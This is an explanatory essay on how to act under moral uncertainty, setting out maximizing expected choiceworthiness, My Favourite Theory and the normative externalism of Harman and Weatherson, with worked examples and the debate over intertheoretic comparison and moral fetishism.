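# The Case Against Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness Under Moral Uncertainty

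## Moral uncertainty and two ways to reject expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is having some credence in more than one moral theory or moral claim, even when one knows all the relevant non-moral facts. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know whether she may have the meal, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. If she doubted instead whether the nets work, her uncertainty would be factual, and a good trial might remove it.

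How to act under moral uncertainty is an old question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians in the seventeenth century held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century and have discussed it steadily since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

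Many philosophers now treat maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as the default answer. A person who follows MEC weighs each moral theory by how likely she thinks it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Its critics fall into two camps. One agrees that a person's moral credences should guide her but objects to how MEC combines them. The other thinks those credences usually have no bearing on what she should do.

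### The objective and the subjective "should"

Both camps, and the defenders of MEC, rely on a distinction between two senses of "should". Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, explains it with the case of Anne, who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure but is in fact poison. It seems true that Anne did something she shouldn't have done, since she poisoned him. This is the objective "should", which depends on how the world is, whatever anyone believes about it. It also seems true that she did what she should have done, since she had every reason to think she was saving him. This is the subjective "should", which depends on a person's state of mind.

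Some philosophers add a "prospective" sense, which depends on the person's evidence and so differs from the subjective sense when her beliefs don't fit that evidence. MacAskill and his co-authors leave open whether MEC should use the credences a person has or the ones she ought to have. Harman rejects MEC on either reading.

The act that one subjectively should choose isn't always the one most likely to be objectively right. The philosopher Frank Jackson shows this with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will very likely relieve it without quite curing it. One of two other drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Each of those two has an even chance of being the objectively right choice, while the first drug has no chance. Yet Jill should plainly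 prescribe the first drug. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, the first drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of 0.

Jill's doubts are all about facts, and Harman accepts that factual doubts can affect what a person subjectively "should" do. The dispute over MEC is about whether moral doubts should be included in the same calculation.

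### How MEC works

The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. A theory need not be consequentialist to supply such a measure; it only has to imply that some options are better or worse than others, and by roughly how much. Write C(T) for a person's credence in theory T, and CW(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A, with a subscript for the theory that assigns it. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then:

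EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

MEC is the rule of choosing an option for which this total is highest.

Harman's main example is a person, B, who is 90% sure that an act is morally required, though not doing it would be only a minor wrong. B has a 10% credence that the act is deeply wrong. Harman gives no numbers for the stakes, so the scores below are illustrative.

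| | First view (credence 0.9) | Second view (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| Refrain | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

Under MEC, B should refrain, even though B thinks that refraining is very probably wrong. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, refraining is the better choice whenever the grave wrong is more than nine times as bad as the minor one. With the scores in the table, where it is a hundred times as bad, B's credence in the second view could fall to just under 1% before acting became the better choice. So under MEC, a small credence in a moral view with high stakes can determine what a person should do. Defenders of MEC regard that as the point of the rule, at least until the credences become tiny and the stakes enormous, when many people find the results hard to accept.

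Their main reason for wanting such a rule is its likeness to ordinary prudence. A homeowner believes that her house won't burn down. She buys fire insurance anyway, and if there is no fire she has simply lost the premium. Nobody thinks her unreasonable. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, offers a larger example of the same kind. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years, and that a device costing a million dollars could deflect it if engineers start building now. We should obviously pay for the device, although there is a 99.9% chance that the money will be wasted. If an unlikely fire or an unlikely asteroid can properly change what people do, it seems that an unlikely but grave moral wrong should be able to change it too. (Brian Weatherson, one of the main critics of MEC, denies that moral risk is like factual risk in this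 way.)

MacAskill and colleagues also describe a moral counterpart to Jill's case. A doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring the human to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. If we take these welfare figures as measures of choiceworthiness, her options come out as follows:

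- Giving everything to the human scores 50 on either view, so the expected total is 50.
- Giving everything to the chimpanzee scores 0 on the first view and 100 on the second, so the expected total is again 50.
- Splitting the drug scores 49 on the first view and 98 on the second, for an expected total of 73.5.

MEC therefore favours splitting the drug, even though Susan knows that doing so is slightly wrong whichever view is true. MacAskill and colleagues think this is the right answer and that either of the other choices would be morally reckless. The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case for MEC. Susan's two views differ only over the chimpanzee, so it is natural to count a unit of human welfare the same on both.

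### Why the sum needs a common scale

Most moral disagreements don't come with a shared unit like that. In B's case, the table simply put a −1 from one moral view and a −100 from another on the same scale. This is an intertheoretic comparison, which compares the size of a value difference on one moral theory with the size of one on another.

MEC requires these comparisons. Suppose we divide both of the second view's scores by 20, so that acting scores −5 and refraining still scores 0. Acting is still the worse option on that view, and if there were other options, the ratios between the gaps separating them would stay the same. But the expected choiceworthiness of acting is now −0.5, against −0.9 for refraining, so MEC favours acting. Adding a fixed amount to both of the second view's scores would make no difference, because both totals would change equally. MEC therefore requires a way to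 compare the gaps between options across theories, but not a measure of how good any single option is in absolute terms.

Harman illustrates the difficulty with someone who has some credence in both utilitarianism and Kantianism, and who could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Utilitarianism requires her to push, while Kantianism forbids it. To apply MEC, she has to know whether letting the five die is as bad on utilitarianism as killing the one is on Kantianism, and it is very hard to see how she could find out. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to changing money. The difficulty is finding an exchange rate between two moral theories that isn't arbitrary. This doesn't require a universal moral unit, just as two national currencies can have an exchange rate without a world currency. Doubt that any such rate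 exists is a major reason people are drawn to the first alternative to MEC.

### Two kinds of rejection

That alternative is My Favourite Theory (MFT), the rule that one should choose an option permitted by the moral theory one has most credence in. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014, and Gustafsson gave it up in 2022. Like MEC, MFT makes what a person should do depend on her moral credences. If B's credence in the first view dropped from 90% to 40%, what B should do would change. But MFT uses the credences only to pick out a theory, which B then follows while ignoring the rest, so there is no need to compare stakes across theories. Assuming that B's 90% belongs to a single theory, MFT implies that B should act, even if the −100 in the table were replaced with minus a million.

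The second, deeper kind of rejection includes Weatherson's normative externalism, the view that the most important standards for judging acts and beliefs do not depend on what the agent believes those standards to be. In Harman's version, which she calls Actualism, what a person subjectively should do usually depends on the true morality and that person's non-moral beliefs. Moral beliefs matter only when they are evidence about the non-moral facts. If someone is warned by an adviser whose sound moral views they share that pressing a button may be gravely wrong, that is a reason to think the button may hurt somebody. Harman opposes uncertaintism, the view that how one should act, in an important sense, depends on one's moral credences. MFT and MEC are both forms of uncertaintism in this broad sense, and if Actualism is true, nobody needs to solve the puzzle about exchange rates in order to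 act well.

Actualism gives no verdict on B until we specify what the act is. Harman fills in the details in several ways, and three of these versions show how far the positions differ.

Barbara, a police officer who is a bad shot, has promised her superior that she will practise today. She is 90% sure that the shooting range is clear, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, where a bullet would very likely hit the cleaner. Barbara is uncertain about whether anyone is there, but not about morality.

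Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, just as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to. Lately he has been listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he has a 10% credence that the speaker is right. The speaker doesn't dispute any of the non-moral facts as Bob understands them.

Bernard is a slaveholder in the United States in the early 1800s. He is 90% sure that he is morally required to beat the people he enslaves when they disobey, though he thinks refraining would not be seriously wrong. After hearing abolitionist speeches, he has a 10% credence that the beatings are deeply wrong.

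The table shows what each person should do under each view, assuming the stakes on the less likely moral view are high enough to determine what MEC recommends.

| | MEC | MFT | Actualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara | Don't shoot | Don't shoot | Don't shoot |
| Bob | Don't teach Sue | Teach Sue | Teach Sue |
| Bernard | Don't beat anyone | Carry on with the beatings | Don't beat anyone |

All three views give the same answer about Barbara, because any plausible theory she might favour already forbids taking that risk with someone's life. MEC gives what most readers will think is the right answer about Bernard and the wrong one about Bob, and MFT does the reverse. Actualism gives the right answer about both. Harman suspects that uncertaintism is attractive because of cases like Bernard's. But on her view, his 10% credence is irrelevant to why he should stop, which is that he knows he is beating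 captive people who work for him without pay, and that beating them is in fact wrong.

Actualism has an advantage in this comparison, however, because the person telling the story already knows which moral view is true and Bernard doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reject views like actualism because people can't easily find out which moral principles are true but still have to decide what to do. Harman would not accept that this difficulty excuses Bernard, and her main argument against uncertaintism is about blame.

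That argument relies on a distinction between two ways of caring about morality. People who care de re care about the things that in fact matter morally, such as other people's welfare or their own promises, while people who care de dicto want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Bernard's new doubts might trouble him if he cared de dicto, since they are about whether he is acting rightly. If he cared de re about the people he beats, he would have had enough reason to stop before he heard any abolitionist speeches.

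## My Favourite Theory: acting on the moral theory you find most likely

Gracely's *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996) considers someone whose most plausible ethical system mildly supports an action that a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely argued that ethical systems conceive of morality so differently that comparing degrees of support between them is "intrinsically invalid", and concluded that a person should follow the most defensible one. Ted Lockhart later gave this rule the unflattering name My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson, however, thinks many people already act this way, in that they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory prescribes.

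Gustafsson and Torpman gave the rule its fullest defence in their 2014 paper, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. Their main argument is that a person who follows MFT will make consistent choices over time without having to compare stakes across theories. MEC is also consistent, but only if she can make these comparisons, which may be arbitrary. My Favourite Option (MFO), the rule that one should choose the option most likely to be right, doesn't need the comparisons but can lead to cyclical choices.

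### How My Favourite Option leads to a certain loss

A circle needs only three theories and three options. The credences here are illustrative.

| | T₁ (credence 0.4) | T₂ (credence 0.3) | T₃ (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose someone has A and may swap it for C. T₂ and T₃ both rank C above A, so swapping is 60% likely to be right, and under MFO she swaps. Next she may swap C for B. T₁ and T₂ rank B above C, so this swap is 70% likely to be right, and she makes it. Finally, she may swap B for A−, which is just like A except that it is slightly worse according to all three theories. T₁ and T₃ still rank A− above B, so she swaps again. She began with A and now has A−, which is worse whichever theory is true.

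Philosophers call this a value pump, after the "money pump" that takes money from a trader whose preferences go round in a circle. MFT isn't open to it. Someone who follows MFT here acts on T₁, which ranks A highest, so she never makes the first swap. If T₁ itself ranked options in a circle, she could still lose out, but Gustafsson thinks the fault would then lie with T₁.

A person who looks ahead can avoid this particular trap. Once she has C, she can see that taking B will lead her to A−, so she stops at C, which is 60% likely to be better than A−. MacAskill and colleagues think that whether people should look ahead like this is a separate question from how to handle moral uncertainty, and they doubt that value pumps show much. Gustafsson disagrees, and in 2020 he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump designed to work on people with foresight.

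### The stakes objection and the search for an exchange rate

Critics usually object that MFT ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 0.51 credence that harming people is no worse than letting them come to harm, and 0.49 credence that it is much worse. She could seriously harm many people to spare others a slightly greater harm. Doing nothing is a minor wrong on the view she finds more likely, while stepping in is a grave wrong on the other. MFT and MFO both imply that she should step in, which MacAskill and colleagues call morally reckless.

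Gustafsson and Torpman answered that this objection assumes the kind of intertheoretic comparison they reject, because it claims that more is at stake on the view with 0.49 credence. If every exchange rate between the two theories is arbitrary, it isn't true that the stakes are higher on either.

This answer is less convincing in the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, one of them a chimpanzee. MFT never allows her to split the drug, because both of the views she takes seriously forbid it. Suppose we have no idea how the views compare, and we multiply every score on the view that counts the chimpanzee's welfare by an unknown factor, k. Splitting the drug still has the highest expected choiceworthiness for any k between about 0.02 and 24.5. Someone could think that every precise value of k is arbitrary and still accept that a reasonable one would fall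 in that range. Gracely would reject even that, because Gracely thinks the two views can't be compared at all.

Gustafsson and Torpman rejected three proposals for finding an exchange rate between moral theories. Lockhart's equity principle treats the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. But the exchange rate then changes whenever the options change. Tarsney explains in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that the principle can therefore require a course of action that is worse than an alternative on every theory the person takes seriously. Andrew Sepielli suggested using reactive attitudes such as blame, so that two gaps in value are equal if they correspond to equal intervals of blame. This only helps if we can compare amounts of blame across theories, which seems no easier than comparing value. Jacob Ross proposed setting the rate using choices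 about which two theories agree. Sepielli once had a similar idea, but MacAskill pointed out that two theories can agree in several places, each of which may give a different rate.

Later defenders of comparisons have often made more limited claims. Tarsney's example is Clara, who is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is good, but doesn't know whether beauty is also good in itself. Both theories she is considering give pleasure the same value for the same reasons, so pleasure can serve as the common unit. If her credence that beauty matters is 0.5, she should count beauty at half the value it would have if it did matter. Someone unsure whether only pleasure matters or only knowledge matters can also compare the two theories if she has some credence in a third that values both. But Tarsney admits that the method may fail if Clara's theories give different accounts of why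 pleasure matters. He claims only that comparisons are sometimes possible, and that failures elsewhere are no reason to ignore the stakes in cases like hers.

Even this is disputed. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare with one that also counts animal welfare, and think it obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. A 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute replies that one could just as well say human welfare matters more on the human-only view, where nothing else counts. That reply seems strained for someone like Clara, whose opinion of pleasure doesn't change when she starts to wonder about beauty.

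In the report's other, more troubling example, the world's population could rise from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness fell by half. Total utilitarianism favours this change, and average utilitarianism opposes it. If one unit of total happiness on the first theory counts as much as one unit of average happiness on the second, there is 12 billion times as much at stake on total utilitarianism, so average utilitarianism hardly affects the decision. Gustafsson agrees that this exchange rate is implausible, and he thinks any other would be arbitrary.

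In *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) suggests that the source of a person's moral doubt affects whether they can justifiably compare values across the possibilities they are considering. His character Inti has conflicting intuitions about eating fish. She assigns eating it a value of 1 if animal suffering is negligible and −6 if it isn't, and avoiding it a value of −1 either way. With equal credence in each possibility, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has −1, so she shouldn't eat it. She can compare the two possibilities because she assigned the values in both herself, using the same unit. Someone who is unsure whether to side with Peter Singer or with the philosopher W. D. Ross has no such unit, and Aboodi knows of no way to justify a comparison for them.

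MacAskill makes the bolder proposal that all moral theories assign value on one universal scale. Gustafsson grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks the arbitrariness returns in another form. On such a scale, two versions of utilitarianism could rank everything identically, but with every difference in value twice as large on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally well. A person has no basis for deciding how to divide her credence between them, yet what MEC recommends may depend on how she does.

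*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) avoids the need for a moral exchange rate by asking how much a person would want each option, supposing a given theory were true. Her own desires then provide a single scale. As a result, two people with the same moral credences may rationally act differently because one of them cares less about morality. Makins can accept this because his subject is how to pursue one's own ends, but his rule doesn't settle how seriously a person should take a moral risk.

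So the reply to the stakes objection works best for theories with very little in common. For people like Clara and Inti, whose doubts are narrower, MFT makes no use of information they seem to have.

### Ties and dominance

MFT also needs some repairs. The simplest version gives no guidance when two theories tie for most likely, and allowing a person to follow either of them has strange results. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who finds a pro-choice view and a radical anti-abortion view equally likely. He could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, as the anti-abortion view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, as the pro-choice view permits.

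Gustafsson and Torpman therefore added the condition that, among tied theories, a person may not act on the one she has violated most recently. If John violates the pro-choice view on Wednesday, he can't act on it on Thursday. This stops him from going back and forth, but it also binds him, for as long as the tie lasts, to whichever view he happens to follow first. Two people with the same credences and the same options could have to act differently because of an arbitrary choice one of them made years ago.

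MFT has a further problem when the favourite theory is indifferent. Suppose a theory with 0.6 credence permits both A and B, while a theory with 0.4 credence permits A and forbids B. Only B might be wrong, yet MFT as it stands allows either. The fourth version of the rule solves this by ranking theories by credence. If the favourite theory doesn't settle the matter, the person consults her next favourite, and so on down the list. Philosophers call such an ordering lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

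MacAskill and colleagues accept that these changes solve both problems, though the rule is no longer simple. Their main objection is to a feature all four versions share.

### What counts as one theory?

Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism, which requires killing the one, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, so under MFT she should kill. Then she notices that what she called utilitarianism is really two slightly different theories, and she gives each of them 0.3. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so under MFT she should not kill, even though she has learned nothing that bears on whether to kill the one person.

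To prevent this, MFT needs a rule for counting theories. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories are versions of the same theory only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice in which they prescribe different acts. They tested the rule on someone who has 0.01 credence in utilitarianism and divides the rest among 100 versions of Kantianism, so each version has slightly less than 0.01. If she is certain that the Kantian versions will never differ in practice, they count as one theory with 0.99 credence. If she thinks they might differ even once, they remain 100 separate theories and utilitarianism is her favourite.

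MacAskill's variant makes this look worse. Tracy has 0.02 credence in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she divides that 0.98 among 98 versions, giving each 0.01. She must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. All 98 versions favour the more equal option, and they disagree only in a few rare cases unrelated to this choice. MFT still implies that she should follow utilitarianism, even though she is 98% sure it is false.

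Gustafsson replies that the objection must depend on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is MFO, which leads to value pumps. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. In that case there must be some principled way of grouping theories, and MFT can use it. Saying only that a theory with a tiny credence shouldn't decide the matter doesn't help either, because this is a weaker form of MFO and can also produce a cycle. If someone divides her credence equally among 100 theories that rank 100 options in rotation, every step round the cycle is 99% likely to be right.

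MacAskill and colleagues deny relying on any rule against acts that are almost certainly wrong, since MEC itself sometimes recommends such acts. Gustafsson appeals to a better way of grouping theories, but MFT is incomplete until someone says what that grouping is.

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes a possible way to complete MFT. Under coarse-grained MFT, a person groups together all the theories whose stakes she can compare, then follows the group in which she has most credence, weighing the theories within it much as under MEC. This lets different versions of commonsense morality count as one. Without the grouping, someone who is 99% sure of commonsense morality may not have even 1% credence in any complete version of it, because she is unsure of many details, such as exactly how wrong it is to break a promise.

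This saves the most intuitive verdicts, but only by reintroducing comparisons between theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if Tracy can't compare the versions of prioritarianism, she faces her original problem again. Makins thinks she may well be unable to compare them, because even theories that agree about the nature of value don't include a way to match up their scales.

### Gustafsson's argument against his own view

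Gustafsson gave up MFT in 2022 for a different reason. He had found that it fails a test much like the one he and Torpman had used against MFO.

Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new paper contains a good argument for one of them, but not which one. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports by ε and lower her credence in the other by the same amount. She must then choose between "up" and "down", with the values below.

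| | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T₁: up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports T₁: down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports T₂: up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports T₂: down | 4 | 4 |

Under MFT she will go up whichever theory the paper supports, because that theory will be her favourite and will rank 5 above 4. Let ε be 0.1, so that she ends up with 0.6 credence in the theory the paper supports and 0.4 in the other. There is a 1/2 chance that the paper supports T₁, and T₁ would then have 0.6 credence, so the probability that T₁ is true and the paper supports it is 0.3. Dividing by her initial credence of 0.5 in T₁ gives a 0.6 probability that the paper supports T₁ if T₁ is true. If T₁ is true, the expected value of always going up is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The table is symmetrical, so the figures are the same on T₂.

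More generally, always going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is below 4 whenever ε is less than 1/4. Before she opens the paper, she can be certain that if she follows MFT, her plan will be worse in expectation on both theories than another plan she could follow. Gustafsson thinks no adequate rule for moral uncertainty would lead to this.

The old defence doesn't work here, because the argument never compares values across theories. It compares 3.4 with 4 on T₁, and then separately on T₂. If we multiplied every value on T₂ by a million, the plan of always going down would still be better on each theory.

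The values oddly depend on what a philosophy paper concludes, but Gustafsson also gives a more complicated case in which they don't. After she reads the paper, a random event decides which of two choices she faces. In one, going up is worth 7 on T₁ and 1 on T₂, and in the other these values are reversed. Going down is worth 6 on both theories in either choice. With ε at 0.1, following MFT has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while always going down has an expected value of 6.

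She could avoid the loss through resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it. At the start, T₁ requires her to go up only if the paper supports T₁, and T₂ requires her to go up only if it supports T₂. Neither permits the plan of always going up, so a resolute version of MFT would rule it out. But she would then have to ignore the argument she had just read, and Gustafsson sees no reason why her credences at one earlier moment should govern everything she does afterwards.

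Other rules share MFT's problem. Under MFO she also goes up each time, because up is 60% likely to be right. The Borda rule, borrowed from voting theory, scores an option on each theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and weights the scores by credence. Up gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and down gets −0.2. Variance normalization rescales the theories so that their values are equally spread out. With only two options, that makes the gap between up and down the same size on both theories, so she again goes up, the option with the higher credence. MacAskill and colleagues defend these last two methods for theories whose stakes can't be compared directly, so Gustafsson's argument also threatens the fallback rules that defenders of MEC have proposed.

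He thinks the result is general. Without comparisons, all we can say about either choice is that two theories disagree about two options and one theory is slightly more credible. It is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible theory. Some of these rules could avoid the loss by considering every plan that was available at the start, but then what she should do after reading the paper would depend on options she no longer has.

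MEC passes the test as long as she keeps to one exchange rate. Suppose a unit of value on T₂ is worth k units on T₁. With ε at 0.1, under MEC she should go up after a paper supporting T₁ only if k is less than 0.5, and after a paper supporting T₂ only if k is greater than 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so she will never follow the losing plan, even if she chose k at random.

Gustafsson concludes that MEC might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, even if its exchange rates, and so some of its recommendations, are arbitrary. The remaining possibility he mentions is that rationality requires certainty in a single moral theory. That would remove the need for exchange rates, but a person with doubts still wouldn't know which theory to be certain of.

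## Weatherson: why moral risk is not like physical risk

MEC, MFT and their rivals all make what a person should do depend on her moral credences. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that moral doubt as such shouldn't affect her choice. Under his normative externalism, the standards that matter most apply to a person even if her evidence favours different ones. An obvious objection is that it seems reckless, and therefore wrong, to do something that may be a grave wrong when a safe alternative is available. Weatherson replies that moral recklessness is not a kind of wrongdoing.

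### The "Might" Argument

Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser. She reaches for an unmarked bottle of what she thinks is syrup, then remembers that she had arsenic in a similar bottle last week. She is fairly sure she threw the arsenic out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu and would prefer the steak. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating meat is permissible, but she isn't certain.

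Both women are right, since the bottle contains syrup and, in the story, eating meat is permissible. Both also have a safe option. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but that Martha may eat the steak. He makes Martha's view correct so that recklessness is the only thing she could be guilty of. He doesn't mean that people may act on any moral view they are nearly sure of.

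According to the "Might" Argument, Martha should not eat the steak because eating it might be wrong and eating the tofu definitely isn't. The argument needs another premise to connect what might be wrong with what she should do. The simplest candidate is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible.

Suppose Martha is certain of this principle, and knows that she is 95% sure that eating the steak is permissible and completely sure that eating the tofu is. The principle then implies that eating the steak is wrong. She can work this out, so she should be certain that it is wrong, but then she can't also be 95% sure that it is permissible. To be consistent, she must be certain either that she may eat the steak or that she may not. Weatherson finds this absurd, because these questions are hard and a person can coherently be unsure of the answers.

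The contradiction disappears if "wrong" has two senses. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, mentions Catholic theologians who held that an act is a "formal" sin if there is any chance that it is a "material" one. Similarly, Martha could be sure that eating the steak is subjectively wrong while doubting that it is objectively wrong. Weatherson acknowledges that such repairs are possible and mentions Lockhart's proposal that the risky choice is irrational rather than wrong. He declines to refute them one by one because someone could always propose another.

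Sepielli also rejects the "Might" Argument, although he thinks moral credences matter. What Martha subjectively should do also depends on how wrong eating the steak might be and on the reasons in favour of it. MEC accounts for both, so the argument's failure does not refute it. To refute MEC, Weatherson has to show that Martha's doubt differs in kind from Carla's.

### Risking your welfare, whatever it is

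He does this with an analogy to prudence. Ricky is in Carla's position, except that the cake is for himself. He would be irrational to use the bottle, because he would be risking his life for a slightly better cake.

In one of Weatherson's examples, Bob is almost sure that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but a colleague thinks that appreciating beauty is good for people in itself. Visual art leaves Bob cold, and he has already learned what he can from it. He could easily stop at a gallery on his way home, but he doesn't. In another example, Bruce would enjoy the gallery, though not as much as playing video games with his friends. He has a small credence in the view that "higher" pleasures such as art count for more, but he plays the games anyway. Bob's and Bruce's doubts are mistaken, and Weatherson thinks both act rationally.

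Someone might object that Bob could be seriously harming his own welfare for no gain, which is irrational. Weatherson replies that this confuses two claims:

- It is irrational for Bob to risk the things that in fact make up his welfare for no gain.
- It is irrational for Bob to risk anything that might turn out to be part of his welfare for no gain.

Weatherson accepts only the first, and it gives Bob no reason to visit the gallery, because skipping it doesn't endanger his health, happiness or friendships. Ricky would be endangering his life. Carla would also be endangering people who certainly matter. Martha, however, knows what happened to the cow and is unsure only about its moral importance.

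This distinction shows how someone could treat the two kinds of risk differently, but the case for doing so depends on intuitions about Bob that Tarsney doesn't share. He suspects that readers side with Bob because they find it implausible that looking joylessly at paintings improves a life. He suggests a more realistic doubt, based on psychologists' distinction between how good people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. Even if someone is confident, and right, that only the feelings matter, it still seems reasonable for her to give up a little pleasure now and then for an experience she will remember with more satisfaction. If so, people can sensibly hedge against being wrong about what is good for them.

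### The charge of moral fetishism

Weatherson's main objection to hedging is about the motive it requires. Bruce would have more fun with his friends and wouldn't learn anything at the gallery, so he would go only if he wanted his life to go well, whatever that involves. Weatherson thinks it is healthier to want the particular things that make a life good. Likewise, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, in the story, she doesn't need to. She would refuse the steak only if she cared about morality as such.

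Michael Smith called this kind of motive a fetish in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Tarsney explains, Smith was arguing against philosophers who think that someone can sincerely judge an act right without having any motivation to do it. These philosophers have to explain why a good person's motives change when her moral judgments do, as when a utilitarian becomes a Kantian and starts keeping promises she would once have broken. Smith thought they would have to say she has a basic desire to do whatever is right. He objected that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and their friends, and that caring only about doing right is a vice.

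Sepielli considers how this could become an argument against hedging:

1. Anyone who hedges against moral risk is moved by morality as such.
2. This is a bad motive.
3. If people can follow a rule only from a bad motive, the rule is false.

Weatherson doesn't state the third premise, because he argues from the analogy with Bob. Sepielli thinks Weatherson still needs it, since a similarity between Bob's and Martha's motives matters only if bad motives count against a rule.

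Sepielli rejects all three premises. If Martha has some credence that the cow's suffering matters, she might be moved by the suffering itself, though less strongly than if she were sure. Tarsney adds Jamie Dreier's suggestion that good people want to care about whatever matters. Someone who suspects that animals matter could then develop some concern for them, which would move her without any thought of rightness.

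Weatherson has a partial answer to this. In his example, Annie loves her brother Jack and then hears weak evidence that he once did something horrible. Her credence that he did it rises slightly, but she values their relationship as much as before. So a person's credences about what is valuable can change without changing what she values. This shows that Martha's doubt might not make her care about the cow, but to support the first premise, Weatherson would have to show that it couldn't make her care.

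Weatherson also makes two concessions that narrow his argument. He allows that someone could reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly, and that meat-eating might be cowardly because it lets others do the killing, though he thinks other considerations can easily outweigh this reason. Cowardice is a "thick" concept, meaning that it describes an act as well as judging it, unlike a "thin" concept such as wrongness. Sepielli replies that murder is also a thick concept, and that Martha might worry that eating meat is tantamount to murder.

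Weatherson also concedes that if someone thinks killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and believes there is a real chance that cows have souls, she would be immoral to eat them. His argument applies only to people who are unsure about right and wrong, and he says he doesn't know whether people who worry about eating meat are mostly unsure about that, about facts, or about virtues and vices.

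### Is it bad to care about doing right?

Smith criticized people who care only about doing right. Sepielli describes a more attractive character, who acts out of concern for others when she is confident about what matters, and aims at rightness itself only when she isn't. Weatherson thinks rightness shouldn't be among a person's motives at all. This makes it hard for him to explain people who make sacrifices because their conscience tells them to. He has to say they are really moved by something else, such as justice or people's welfare, even if they can't say what it is. He admits this isn't ideal. Tarsney gives the example of someone who returns an overpaid tax refund "because it was the right thing to do", and acting from that motive hardly seems like a vice.

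Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, starts from the view, accepted by many critics of hedging, that an act has moral worth only if the person is responding to genuine moral reasons. She argues that obstacles can create such reasons. If a corrupt representative is blocking just laws, a citizen has a reason to vote the representative out or, if she can't, to look for another way to get the laws passed. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, so when someone can't resolve her doubts but has a safe option, those doubts can give her a genuine reason to take it.

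Hicks also explains why a desire to do right sometimes looks bad. Anthony is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun, and says he just wants to do the right thing. Fatima says the same when deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism. Hicks thinks the problem with Anthony is that his idea of rightness could include anything. She acknowledges that she hasn't fully defended her claim that a person's imperfections can create moral reasons, and a normative externalist could reject it.

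Sepielli doesn't think a bad motive would make the rule false. We wouldn't tell someone to avoid an otherwise good act because she could do it only from a bad motive. If she avoided it for that reason, she would show an even odder fetish than the one Weatherson condemns. Refusing to hedge wouldn't improve her motives either, because she would take a leap of faith that looks reckless from her own point of view. This reply is the most damaging of the three, since it holds even if Smith and Weatherson are right about how good people think.

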